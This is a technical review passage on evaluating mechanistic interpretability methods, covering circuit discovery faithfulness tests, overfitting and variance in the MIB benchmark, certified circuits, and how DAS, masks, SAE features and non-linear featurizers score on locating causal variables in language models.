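In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to prune edges from GPT-2 small, rewarding it for finding small, faithful circuits. Because an agent might earn the reward without finding the mechanism, Khadka added three tests: the circuit should contain the components that earlier researchers found by hand, removing it should destroy the behaviour, and a random circuit of the same size should fail.

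The agent's circuits passed for seven behaviours it was not trained on. For the six behaviours with a list of known components, the circuits contained 42 of the 44 components listed. Removing a circuit did about as much damage as removing every edge, and the random circuits had a faithfulness of 0.

These tests would catch an agent that had learned nothing, but they are not very demanding. The circuits have between 480 and 1,175 edges, and each component of GPT-2 small is connected to about 400 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. If a head counts as found whenever one of its edges is in the circuit, nearly every head would count as found in a random circuit of 480 edges. A random circuit is also a weak baseline, since almost any method that detects something about the task should beat it.

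Ablating a circuit is a weak test unless researchers also check the effect on other behaviours. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 paper on models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, found that ablating one task's component-level circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. These component-level circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks, but they varied too much between examples to describe the task as a whole.

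*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, which offers a broader set of six tests, called pillars.

| Pillar | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | Faithfulness when the rest of the model gets counterfactual signals |
| Ablation | Faithfulness when the rest gets zeros or averages |
| Stability | Overlap between circuits found from different samples of the data |
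| Robustness | Whether the patching score survives paraphrases, distracting sentences and other counterfactuals |
| Baselines | Whether the circuit beats random and weight-based selections of equal size |
| Generalisation | Whether the circuit also works on a related task |

Scores with counterfactual signals and scores with zeros can disagree sharply. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, EAP-GP, a variant of EAP, scored a perfect 1.00 with counterfactual signals but 0.22 with zeros. Another method, CD-T, scored 0.89 and 1.00, but its fifteen highest-ranked components included none of the fifteen heads in the hand-made circuit that Seth and colleagues used for comparison. Twelve of those components were MLP blocks, which the list of heads doesn't cover, so the lack of overlap is weaker evidence of a wrong circuit than it first appears.

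Comparing a circuit with random selections can show that a good score means little. The EAP-IG circuit for the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 also had a perfect patching score, yet it performed only 1.2 times as well as a random selection of the same size. The EAP-IG circuit for the same task in Llama-3.2 had the same patching score but performed 7.2 times as well as a random selection.

Even a circuit that passes all six tests may not be the one the model uses. Five of the tests measure the circuit's output after the researcher has altered the parts of the model around it, so context distortion can affect them all to some degree. The sixth, stability, avoids this problem, but a method with a consistent bias can pass it by returning the same wrong circuit every time.

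## Circuits that depend on the benchmark's own prompts

Many circuit discovery methods return a different circuit when a researcher uses new prompts for the same behaviour. A high score may therefore depend as much on the prompts as on the model. This is a form of overfitting, in which a result fits the data that produced it too closely to hold for other data.

### Four kinds of overfitting

A researcher might find a circuit using 1,000 sentences that all follow the pattern of the one about Mary, John and the apple. The circuit may fit those particular examples and do worse on another 1,000 with different names. It may fit the template, the fixed wording around the names, and fail on "After Mary and John had lunch, John offered an apple to". Or it may fit the task, working for indirect objects but missing a more general ability, such as copying an earlier name, that the model also uses elsewhere.

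A method can also overfit to the benchmark as a whole. Developers keep the variants that raise the average over MIB's eleven model-task pairs, and the method that scores best on those pairs may not score best on others.

A private test set detects overfitting only to the things it changes.

| What the circuit or method fits too closely | Can MIB's private test set detect it? |
|---|---|
| The sampled examples | Yes, if the set is large enough |
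| The sentence template | For indirect objects, but hardly for the other tasks |
| The task | No, because the private set has the same tasks |
| The benchmark's set of tasks and models | No, because the private set has the same pairs |

For indirect objects, the private sentences have new wording as well as new names. Mueller and colleagues report in their appendix that they divided 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places into separate groups for training, validation, public testing and private testing. The leading baseline, EAP-IG-inputs, still does well, with a CMD between 0.01 and 0.04 on this task in all four models. Its figures are identical on the public and private sets, neither of which shares a template with the training data. This is good evidence that its circuits don't depend on the exact wording of the training sentences. However, CMD depends mostly on large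 circuits, which have room for the edges that many different templates need.

The other tasks are weaker tests of wording. The appendix lists six templates for arithmetic, with none marked as reserved for testing. The multiple-choice questions about colours all follow one pattern, and the science questions vary in content but keep the same four-option layout. The type of counterfactual also stays the same between splits. For indirect objects, the circuit track always has a third person do the giving ("Bob gave an apple to"), so the private set doesn't test whether a circuit depends on that contrast.

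### How small a lead the test sets can detect

The splits differ greatly in size.

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| ARC easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
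| ARC challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

If a circuit gets a proportion p of n questions right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). If it gets 90% of 50 questions right, the standard error is 0.042, so its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 82% to 98%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.009.

Testing two methods on the same questions helps, because an easy question is easy for both, but a very small lead could still be due to chance. Suppose one circuit gets 45 of the 50 right and another gets 43, and they disagree on only four questions, with the first right on three and the second right on one. Four tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 10 times in 16.

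Because CPR and CMD aren't proportions, their sampling error depends on how much the right answer's lead varies between questions, which MIB's tables don't report. Comparing the public and private results gives a rough idea of that error. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, plain EAP narrowly beats EAP-IG-inputs on CMD, where lower is better, by 0.07 to 0.08 on the public test set, but loses by 0.12 to 0.08 on the private one. The order can also change on larger test sets. On indirect objects in GPT-2, exact edge patching has a higher CPR than the hybrid ensemble on the public set, but the ensemble leads by 2.43 to 2.39 on the private set.

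Some methods also give different results depending on the random seed. Arora and colleagues trained Matryoshka attribution with three seeds, using whole components as the units. The standard deviation of CPR was 0.009 on indirect objects in GPT-2 but 0.43 on the harder science questions in Llama-3.1, where the seed used for the published results scored 2.99 and the three seeds averaged 2.50. On that task, a lead of 0.4 could come from the choice of seed alone.

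### Variance under resampling and rephrasing

Changing the prompts can change the circuit itself as well as its score. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish three kinds of variance. Resampling variance means that a new batch of prompts from the same source gives a different circuit. Rephrasing variance means that rewording the same prompts gives a different circuit. Sample-wise variance means that a single circuit is far more faithful on some prompts than on others.

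To measure resampling variance, they took about 10,000 prompts per task, drew four sets of 1,000 without replacement, and found a circuit on each set. They compared every pair of circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They tested two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia on identifying indirect objects, subject-verb agreement, and completing a year with a later one.

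They then tried to reduce this variance with a new method, CEAP, which changes one step of EAP-IG. Both methods move the input gradually from the counterfactual prompt to the original and record the slope of the output at each step. If aₖ is an edge's activation at step k, gₖ the slope there, and K the number of steps, the scores are

EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) · (1/K) Σ gₖ

CEAP: Σ gₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

EAP-IG gives every slope the same weight, while CEAP weights each slope by how far the activation moved during that step. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 3 in the first of two steps and from 3 to 4 in the second, with slopes of 2 and 0. The output rises by 6 in the first step and stays flat in the second. CEAP gives 6, but EAP-IG multiplies the average slope of 1 by the total change of 4 and gives 4.

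Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is the sum of several branches, CEAP's scoring rule always ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching, and that EAP-IG's rule sometimes doesn't. In their experiments, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful.

MIB may barely reward a method for finding more consistent circuits. Arora and colleagues compared the two scoring rules on MIB's validation sets, with whole components as the units, and found average CPRs of 0.83 and 0.82. The leaderboard evaluates one submitted set of circuits and doesn't check whether new prompts would have produced the same ones.

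The value of f can be extreme on individual prompts, but this is mostly harmless. On one agreement sentence, the distance between f and 1 was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 for some larger ones. Wu and colleagues trace such extremes to the denominator of f, which is tiny when the full model barely distinguishes the original prompt from its counterfactual. If the full model's preference changes by 0.01 between the two prompts and the circuit's by 0.21, f is 21, even though the two changes differ by only 0.2. MIB mostly avoids this problem because it averages the preferences over all prompts before dividing.

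The variation in circuits that comes from rephrasing prompts is much harder to remove. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts with various templates and used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each prompt. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also varied with the template on the other tasks and in a small Pythia model.

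More prompts and better scoring reduce resampling variance because it is noise in an estimate. They can't remove rephrasing variance if the model uses different edges for different wordings, because even perfect knowledge of every edge would give a different circuit for each template. The number of possible templates is unlimited, so Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers a whole task. In one case they describe, a circuit found on one sentence was supposed to push the model towards plural verbs, but patching it on another sentence pushed the model towards singular ones.

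The researchers had hoped that sparse models, in which training sets most of the weights to zero, would merge the circuits for different templates. On two programming tasks, circuits for different templates did overlap more as the models became sparser. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, so the models may just have been reusing their few remaining parts for everything.

### Whether different edges do different work

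Most of this evidence concerns which edges the circuits share, but two circuits with few edges in common can still perform the same function. Makou and colleagues concluded this after finding that circuits for copying rare words and circuits for copying common words had different edges but worked on each other's words. They repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with subject-verb agreement, varying how common the subject noun was. In all five models the circuits again looked different, but the edges that most of them shared recovered nearly all of their accuracy.

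The two studies are compatible because Makou and colleagues changed the words within a fixed sentence pattern, while Wu and colleagues changed the pattern. A new pattern puts the names or nouns in different positions, so a model is more likely to process them differently. Circuits for the same group of templates also overlap substantially, which suggests that the differences aren't just random choices between interchangeable edges. But wording could consistently favor some of these edges over others without changing the computation.

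A fairly simple experiment would help settle whether the model really uses different circuits for different templates. Researchers could find a circuit on one template, ablate everything else, and test what remains on the other templates. If it works there too, the circuits differ mainly in appearance. A 2026 study by Franco and colleagues, discussed by Makou and colleagues, found separate families of circuits for differently worded indirect-object prompts but did not include this test. It also found that the same name-mover head could play the same role under different templates while carrying different internal signals. Whether two circuits count as different may therefore depend on whether one compares the roles of their heads or the signals those heads carry.

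The negative result on word frequency does not rule out slight specialisation, because the test could reliably detect only accuracy advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Certified circuits

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) propose keeping only the parts of a circuit that would remain if the prompts changed slightly. Their procedure works with any discovery method.

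1. Delete each prompt from the dataset at random with a fixed probability, for example 60%.
2. Run the discovery method on what is left and record which components or edges it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each one appears.
4. Keep those that appear in more than a set share of the runs, for example 95%, and rule out those that are absent from more than that share. The method abstains on the rest, which also stay out of the circuit.

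The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, adding, removing or replacing up to r prompts can't reverse any of the decisions to keep or rule out an edge. If p is the probability of deletion and τ is the required share, then

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Suppose someone replaces one prompt. With p at 60%, that prompt is missing from 60% of the random subsets, so those subsets stay the same. At worst, the replacement changes the result in the other 40%, and an edge that had 95% of the votes still has at least 55%, a majority. With two replacements, only 36% of the subsets would be unaffected and the edge could lose its majority, so r is 1.

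Deleting more prompts strengthens the guarantee. At a deletion rate of 99%, r rises to 59. But the discovery method then uses only about 1% of the data in each run, which for MIB's 110 multiple-choice training questions would be a single question. A thousand runs take only about 2.4 times as long as one, because the method can reuse most of its calculations.

Anani and colleagues tested the procedure on GPT-2 small, using EAP-IG to discover circuits. On ordinary indirect-object prompts, the certified and uncertified circuits both reached 100% accuracy, but the certified one needed 13% of the edges and the uncertified one 30%. On a harder version of the task with shifted prompts, certification raised the best accuracy from 85% to 91% with circuits of almost the same size. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team tuned the deletion rate and threshold for each language task and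 reported the best setting. They also measure accuracy, so they don't show how certification would affect CPR or CMD.

The procedure was more revealing on images. In a network that recognises digital watches, the neurons the procedure abstained on responded mostly to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches but aren't part of the watch.

This remedies dependence on individual examples, but it guarantees little about templates, because rewording a dataset of 1,000 prompts counts as 1,000 replacements, far beyond any radius the team achieved. A researcher could put many templates in the dataset and keep the edges that survive. But if different templates use different edges, the certified circuit might contain only the few they share, which might not be enough to do the task.

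### Transfer to other tasks

A circuit that also works on a related task is less likely to be a product of one dataset. Arora and colleagues used the ranking Matryoshka had learned on one task in Llama-3.1 to build circuits for another. Rankings transferred well between MIB's subtraction task and an addition task and a months task, both from another study. The same two attention heads ranked near the top for all three tasks, which agrees with earlier research on arithmetic. Rankings generally transferred better between tasks whose rankings were more similar.

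These examples come from pairs selected for strong transfer, so they show that transfer is possible but not how common it is. They also use whole components. Makou and colleagues review several earlier studies with similar results. In one, the circuits for indirect objects and for the colours of objects shared about 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. But they caution that these studies compared heads or other components. Two tasks can share a head but use different connections to and from it, so agreement between components may hide differences between edges.

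### Evidence of overfitting to MIB itself

If developers had overfitted to MIB's public data, scores should drop on the private set. One drop stands out, for Llama-3.1 on the harder science questions, where EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 0.98 on the public test set and 0.31 on the private one, and plain EAP falls from 0.82 to 0.26, about the score of a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues don't explain this drop. Overfitting seems an unlikely cause, because these are standard methods with few settings to tune, and their CMDs on the same questions changed by at most 0.01. A fault in one of the evaluations is at least as plausible.

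The drop may also explain part of Matryoshka's lower test score. Its edge version averaged 6.59 on the validation sets, where Arora and colleagues tuned it, and 5.6 on the private test. Some decline after tuning is normal. But if its validation score of 8.89 on the harder science questions fell as far as the scores of EAP and EAP-IG-inputs did, that alone would lower the average by about 0.5, half of the difference. The one-point gap is therefore weak evidence of overfitting, and it is far too small to affect Matryoshka's first place.

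The private set can't reveal overfitting to the benchmark's choice of tasks and models, so results on other tasks are more relevant. Those results are mixed. Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG, the family that includes MIB's strongest baseline, on their copying task. In models with more than 160 million parameters, its circuits recovered 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from the pruning method ACDC recovered 79 to 99%. A high rank on MIB therefore doesn't guarantee good circuits elsewhere, but this comparison isn't enough to show that anyone overfitted, because MIB's baselines don't include ACDC and the copying study measured accuracy at a single circuit size.

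Matryoshka did better outside the benchmark. Arora and colleagues compared it with integrated gradients and other methods on eight additional tasks in Llama-3.1, four on subject-verb agreement and four on arithmetic. When the units were whole components, Matryoshka had a higher CPR than every other method on all eight tasks, averaging 1.45 against 1.14 for integrated gradients.

These results show that MIB has features that would permit overfitting, such as a fixed set of tasks, few templates and one very small test set, but they don't show that overfitting has happened. Mueller and colleagues suggest checking apparent progress on new models and tasks. The most convincing check would fix the competing methods in advance. The eight additional tasks come closest to this, but Matryoshka's developers chose them. Matryoshka's advantage is also less clear on Compactness, which counts right answers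 instead of measuring how far ahead they are. Its average Compactness over the extended set of tasks is better than that of integrated gradients for some kinds of units and slightly worse for others.

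## How the causal variable track scores a method

A circuit score doesn't show what information the chosen components carry, even when the score is stable. In MIB's causal variable track, the organisers supply an algorithm that a model might be using, and competitors try to find where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables.

### From a hypothesised algorithm to a score

For addition, the hypothesised algorithm is the one taught in school, with a carried digit. Mueller and colleagues illustrate the test with 17 + 25 as the base prompt, which the model has to answer, and 30 + 47 as the counterfactual. The algorithm normally outputs 42 for 17 + 25. When its carried digit is replaced with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, it outputs 32.

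The organisers then make the corresponding change inside the language model.

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the hidden vector at one layer and one position in the text. Call the two vectors h(b) for the base and h(c) for the counterfactual.
2. Apply the featurizer F, which has to be invertible, to both vectors.
3. In F(h(b)), overwrite the selected features Π, the coordinates that supposedly hold the carried digit, with their values from F(h(c)). Leave the other coordinates alone.
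4. Convert the result back with the inverse of F, insert it into the run on 17 + 25, and let the later layers finish.

If the model now answers 32, the pair counts as a success. An answer of 42 would mean that the swap had no effect, and 77 would mean that it had carried over the counterfactual's whole answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of successes over n pairs of prompts:

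IIA = (1/n) Σ [ N(b; Π ← c) = H(b; X ← c) ]

H(b; X ← c) is the algorithm's output on b when variable X is set to its value from c, and N(b; Π ← c) is the model's output after the swap. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs match exactly and 0 otherwise.

The multiple-choice tasks have two variables, the position of the right answer and the symbol that labels it. Suppose the base question has options A to D with the right colour at D, and the counterfactual has options E, Z, F and L with the right colour at F, the third option. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should make the model answer C, the third label in the base question. Swapping in its symbol should make the model answer F. A method must therefore separate two pieces of information that usually vary together.

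### How the baselines look for a variable

A variable doesn't always occupy just a few of the numbers in the hidden vector, though that is the simplest guess. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden vector is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94) and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28). The output is true if the two hidden numbers add up to more than 1.8.

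With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the counterfactual, swapping the first input should make the output true. But swapping the first hidden number gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays false. Undoing the rotation, swapping the first coordinate and rotating again gives a sum of 1.88, and the output is true. The network represents its first input across both hidden numbers.

Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a suitable rotation by gradient descent. The researcher chooses the number of directions, and training adjusts them so that swapping the vector's values along those directions makes the model give the algorithm's answer as often as possible. The loss is a smooth substitute for the exact match in IIA, so DAS, like Matryoshka attribution, trains on nearly the same measure the benchmark scores it on.

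Desiderata-based masking (DBM) leaves the coordinates as they are and learns which ones to swap, with the same kind of trained mask that some circuit methods use to choose edges. Mueller and colleagues apply DBM to three sets of coordinates: the raw numbers in the hidden vector, which they call neurons; the principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most; and the features of publicly available SAEs.

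| Baseline | Where the coordinates come from | What the method learns from the hypothesised algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | Gradient descent on pairs of prompts | The coordinates themselves |
| DBM on raw numbers | The hidden vector as it is | Which coordinates to swap |
| DBM on principal components | Variation in the activations | Which coordinates to swap |
| DBM on SAE features | An SAE that someone trained earlier | Which coordinates to swap |
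| Full vector | The hidden vector as it is | Nothing, because it swaps everything |

The track has no counterpart to circuit size, so its score doesn't penalize a method for swapping more dimensions of the hidden vector. DAS uses 16 directions for the carried digit and the answer's position, but it may swap half the vector's dimensions for the answer's symbol.

### What the methods found

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) adds a useful comparison to MIB's results by swapping as many random directions as DAS uses. The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

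| Variable and model | Random | Full vector | DBM, raw | DBM, principal components | DBM, SAE | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, colour questions, Gemma-2 | 33 (33) | 44 (77) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 77 (93) |
| Position, colour questions, Llama-3.1 | 33 (33) | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |
| Position, ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 33 (33) | 43 (74) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 76 (88) |
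| Position, ARC easy, Llama-3.1 | 33 (33) | 47 (72) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 74 (84) |
| City's continent, Gemma-2 | 61 (62) | 48 (62) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 75 (85) |
| City's continent, Llama-3.1 | 62 (62) | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) |
| City's country, Gemma-2 | 50 (51) | 49 (57) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 57 (67) |
| City's country, Llama-3.1 | 51 (51) | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 58 (64) |
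| Carried digit, Gemma-2 | 26 (26) | 29 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 31 (35) |
| Carried digit, Llama-3.1 | 26 (26) | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |

The random scores differ because a random swap rarely changes the answer, and the share of pairs where no change is correct varies by task. A third of the multiple-choice counterfactuals change only the labels and leave the position unchanged, so doing nothing scores 33%. For addition, half the pairs always change the carried digit and the other half change it about half the time, so doing nothing scores about 25%. For cities, no change is correct on the half of the questions that concern a different attribute from the one swapped. It is also correct when the two cities share the same value, which is especially likely for continents.

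DAS finds the answer's position well compared with these baselines. Muratore and Mathis also tested the position directions outside the benchmark's prompts. They trained the directions in Gemma-2 on questions with capital letters as labels, then changed the labels without retraining. With lowercase letters in both prompts, the swap worked every time. When only the counterfactual had digits as labels, it worked on 92 to 96% of pairs. But when the base question had digits, the model followed the swapped position on only 45 to 49% of pairs, not far above the 32% for no swap. The model answers such questions correctly 95% of the time. So the directions carry a fairly abstract position, but the model seems to use something else as well when the labels are digits.

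The results for cities look more modest when compared with a random swap. DAS scores 75% for continents, 13 or 14 points above that baseline, and the average gain for countries and languages is only 7 points. Swapping the full vector often does worse than a random swap because it changes all the attributes at once.

The evidence for the carried digit is weak. DAS averages 31% in Gemma-2, slightly below masks on the raw numbers, and 54% in Llama-3.1. Even the Llama result probably overstates what DAS found. Mueller and colleagues built half the pairs to change the carried digit while disturbing little else, such as 17 + 75 with the counterfactual 11 + 71. Without its carry, 17 + 75 gives 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71, so a method can succeed on this pair by copying the tens digit of the counterfactual's answer. Mueller and colleagues suspect that DAS did this, because it failed completely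 on random pairs. On a pair such as 17 + 25 with the counterfactual 30 + 47, copying the tens digit gives 72 instead of the correct 32.

The exact-match rule also hides partial effects. At one layer of Gemma-2, Muratore and Mathis's own method scored 46% under this rule. The same directions scored 71% when the test was only whether the model ranked the expected sum above the alternative with the opposite carry. The swap often moved the model toward the expected sum, but the model then output some third number. Choosing between two numbers is an easier test, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but "hardly at all" may be too harsh a verdict on Gemma-2. The carry scores also need some caution because different published versions of MIB give different figures. The table uses figures from the latest version, which Muratore and Mathis could reproduce with the released code.

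IIA doesn't suit indirect objects, because changing one of the two variables there leaves the answer the same. The variables are the position and the identity of the repeated name, and the hypothesised algorithm predicts the right name's lead as

0.048 ± 2.005 (position) ± 0.768 (identity)

with a plus if the variable still matches the sentence and a minus if the swap has inverted it. Inverting the position turns the predicted lead from 2.82 to −1.19, but inverting the identity only reduces it to 1.29. The score is the mean squared error of the prediction. DAS has an error of 2.20 for position, compared with 5.87 for a random swap and 16.19 for no swap, so it clearly captures something. For identity, Mueller and colleagues report an error of 2.08, but Muratore and Mathis got 2.93 when they reran DAS, which is worse than the 2.82 that MIB reports for swapping a whole attention head.

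### Averages across layers and best layers

For each layer, Mueller and colleagues try a few positions in the text and keep the best. They report the average over layers and the score of the best layer, which can rank methods differently. When the variable is the symbol of the right answer in the easy science questions, DAS averages 88 and masks on Gemma-2's raw numbers average 82, but at the best layer DAS scores 94 and the masks score 99.

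The best-layer score can be high for trivial reasons. The full vector scores 99 or 100% on the answer's symbol in every model, because the last layer's vector at the last word already determines the answer. Swapping that vector swaps the answer even if no one has isolated a variable. Taking the maximum over many layers also favours scores that are high by chance, particularly on the colour questions, where Muratore and Mathis had only 122 usable test pairs for Gemma-2.

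The average avoids these problems but depends on how many layers hold the variable. Suppose a model with 20 layers stores the answer's position in only four of them. A method that finds it perfectly there and scores 33% everywhere else averages 46%. Another method might average 60% by finding it imperfectly at every layer, but the first method would better show where the model stores the variable. Muratore and Mathis found that the answer's position is available at most depths, at the label of the right option in early layers and at the last word in later ones. The average is therefore a reasonable summary for this variable, but it would be a poor one for a variable that is present in only a few layers.

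### Why SAE features did no better than raw numbers

Mueller and colleagues compared masks on SAE features with masks on raw numbers for sixteen variable-model pairs across the multiple-choice, city and addition tasks. The SAE masks had a lower average for every pair, by 1 to 14 points. At the best layer, they scored higher on three pairs, by one point each. On city attributes, the SAE masks' averages were all within three points of a random swap.

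DAS predictably beats SAEs, since it builds its directions for the same variable the benchmark tests. Mueller and colleagues treat its scores as a ceiling for methods that aren't fitted to that variable. But this fitting can't explain why SAEs lost to raw numbers, which weren't fitted to the task either. The same masking procedure, with the same information about the algorithm, chose from both sets. If an SAE had a few features that cleanly represented a city's continent, a mask should have been able to find them. The comparison with raw numbers tests a common reason for using SAEs, which is that their features are better units of analysis than the numbers the model already has.

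Another unsupervised method did considerably better than SAE features. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the space of activations into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation around it. They learn these regions without reference to any variable, then use DBM to choose among them. For continents in Gemma-2, the method scored 86%, against 72% for SAE features and 84% for DAS. It beat SAE features on all eight pairs of variable and model they tested, although raw numbers still did better than the regions on three. However, Shafran and colleagues fitted the regions to MIB's own training prompts, while the SAEs came from projects unrelated to the benchmark. Still, the result shows that a method can do well on this track without using the hypothesised algorithm to build its features.

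The comparison puts SAEs at some disadvantage. An SAE reconstructs the hidden vector imperfectly, and Mueller and colleagues add the base prompt's reconstruction error back after the swap. Any part of the variable that the SAE missed therefore keeps its old value, whereas a mask on the raw numbers can act on the whole vector. Training a mask on SAE features also means selecting from a much larger set. That could matter on the colour questions, which have only 110 training prompts, but it is a less convincing explanation for cities, where DBM trained on about 30,000 examples.

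A more basic objection is that the track tests SAEs on a job they weren't designed for. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, distinguishes tasks where a concept is an input from tasks where it is an output. On MIB the concept is an input, because the organisers have already named the continent or the carried digit and have pairs of prompts that differ in it. One can train a direction on such pairs, so there is little need for a dictionary of features. Someone looking for an unexpected bias in a model has no pairs to train on, so they can't use DAS.

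This objection is right about what the track measures, but the result is still relevant, because a dictionary that represents known concepts poorly may well represent unknown ones poorly too. A high IIA requires a complete and separate representation of a concept, but a feature can be a useful clue for an investigator without being one. The track therefore gives a good reason not to use SAEs to manipulate a known variable, but a much weaker reason not to use them for exploration. Finding out whether they help an auditor find hidden behaviour requires a separate test.

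### What high and low scores leave open

Competitors get credit only for finding variables in the organisers' algorithms. If a method discovered that a model adds numbers by first estimating the size of the answer, it would get no credit, and it might score badly for failing to find a carried digit the model doesn't use. Even a success covers only part of the algorithm. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesised algorithm gets the right answer's position from a lookup table, so finding the position doesn't show how the model works out which option is right.

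A high score doesn't guarantee that the model stores the variable itself, either. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, as with "dog" and "mammal". DAS found directions that scored an IIA of 100% for the relation between the words. Further analysis showed that these directions stored the identities of the two words separately, and later layers could work out the relation from them.

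IIA can't detect this difference because it uses only the algorithm's output. Muratore and Mathis take advantage of this with a method that needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, not a working algorithm. The method learns from the model's own probabilities. With the same amount of data and training, it did about as well as DAS on the answer's position in Gemma-2, but worse than DAS on every city attribute.

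MIB also leaves out the model's mistakes, because Mueller and colleagues remove every pair in which the model answers either prompt wrongly. Llama-3.1 answers only 66.5% of the city questions correctly and Gemma-2 70.5%, so this excludes a large share of what the models do. Muratore and Mathis tested the effect of this choice on the easy science questions. They trained one set of directions on the correct answers and another on Gemma-2's own probabilities, including those for questions it gets wrong. They then swapped in activations from 111 new questions that the model answers wrongly. The model adopted the wrong answer 86% of the time with the directions trained on its own probabilities, compared with 72% for those trained on correct answers. On MIB's score, the directions trained on correct answers did slightly better, 71.5 to 70.0, a gap about as large as the variation between training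 runs. A method that explains errors better would therefore gain nothing on the leaderboard.

A low score may mean either that the method is weak or that the variable isn't there. For the carried digit, Mueller and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Testing the method on a network that does have the variable can help. *PLOT* (2026) reports such a test on a small recurrent network that adds four-bit binary numbers, where DAS found the carried digits with an IIA of 99%. DAS can therefore find a carry in at least some networks, which makes it somewhat more likely that Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 add in another way. But the recurrent network processes the digits one at a time, so it has an obvious place to keep each carry, which a large language model lacks. A more convincing control would be a language model trained to use a known carry, much as the InterpBench model contains a known circuit,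 but the variable track has no such model. Even with such a control, DAS could miss a carry that a model stores in a form no rotation can isolate, which is one reason some competitors have turned to non-linear featurizers.

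## Non-linear maps and variables the model may not contain

In the 2025 shared task, the causal variable track received only two entries, both from Hirlimann, Liu and colleagues. DAS looks for a variable by rotating the hidden vector, and both entries extend it with non-linear maps that can also bend the space. The entries scored well, but a flexible enough map can get a perfect score on a model that doesn't use the variable.

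### The two entries

Arad and colleagues describe the more complex entry, the "non-linear" featurizer, as DAS with a small neural network added. The network takes a vector x and computes

h = GeLU(W_u x)
x̂ = tanh(W_d h)

W_u and W_d are learned matrices that expand the vector and shrink it again. GeLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative numbers, and tanh squeezes every number to between −1 and 1. This lets the featurizer combine features in ways that no single direction could capture. The simpler entry, called "orthogonal", uses only the tanh.

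The table compares both entries with the DAS baseline. It gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. A dash means the team did not submit a result.

| Variable and model | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| City's country, Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| City's language, Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
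| Carried digit, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| Position, colour questions, Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Position, colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Symbol, colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |

The orthogonal entry made large gains on cities. It raised the margin over the random swaps that Muratore and Mathis tested in the same model from 13 to 22 points for continents and from 7 to 19 for countries. It did not improve on DAS for the carried digit.

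The extra matrices in the non-linear entry made little difference. Where both entries have scores, their scores are within a point of each other, except on the answer's position in Qwen-2.5, where the non-linear entry leads by three points on a task with only 50 private test questions. The team submitted nothing for Gemma-2, the science questions or indirect objects.

### Why a flexible map can fit any algorithm

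In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under five assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the map can be any invertible function. With that alignment, every swap makes the network output exactly what the algorithm predicts, so IIA is 100%.

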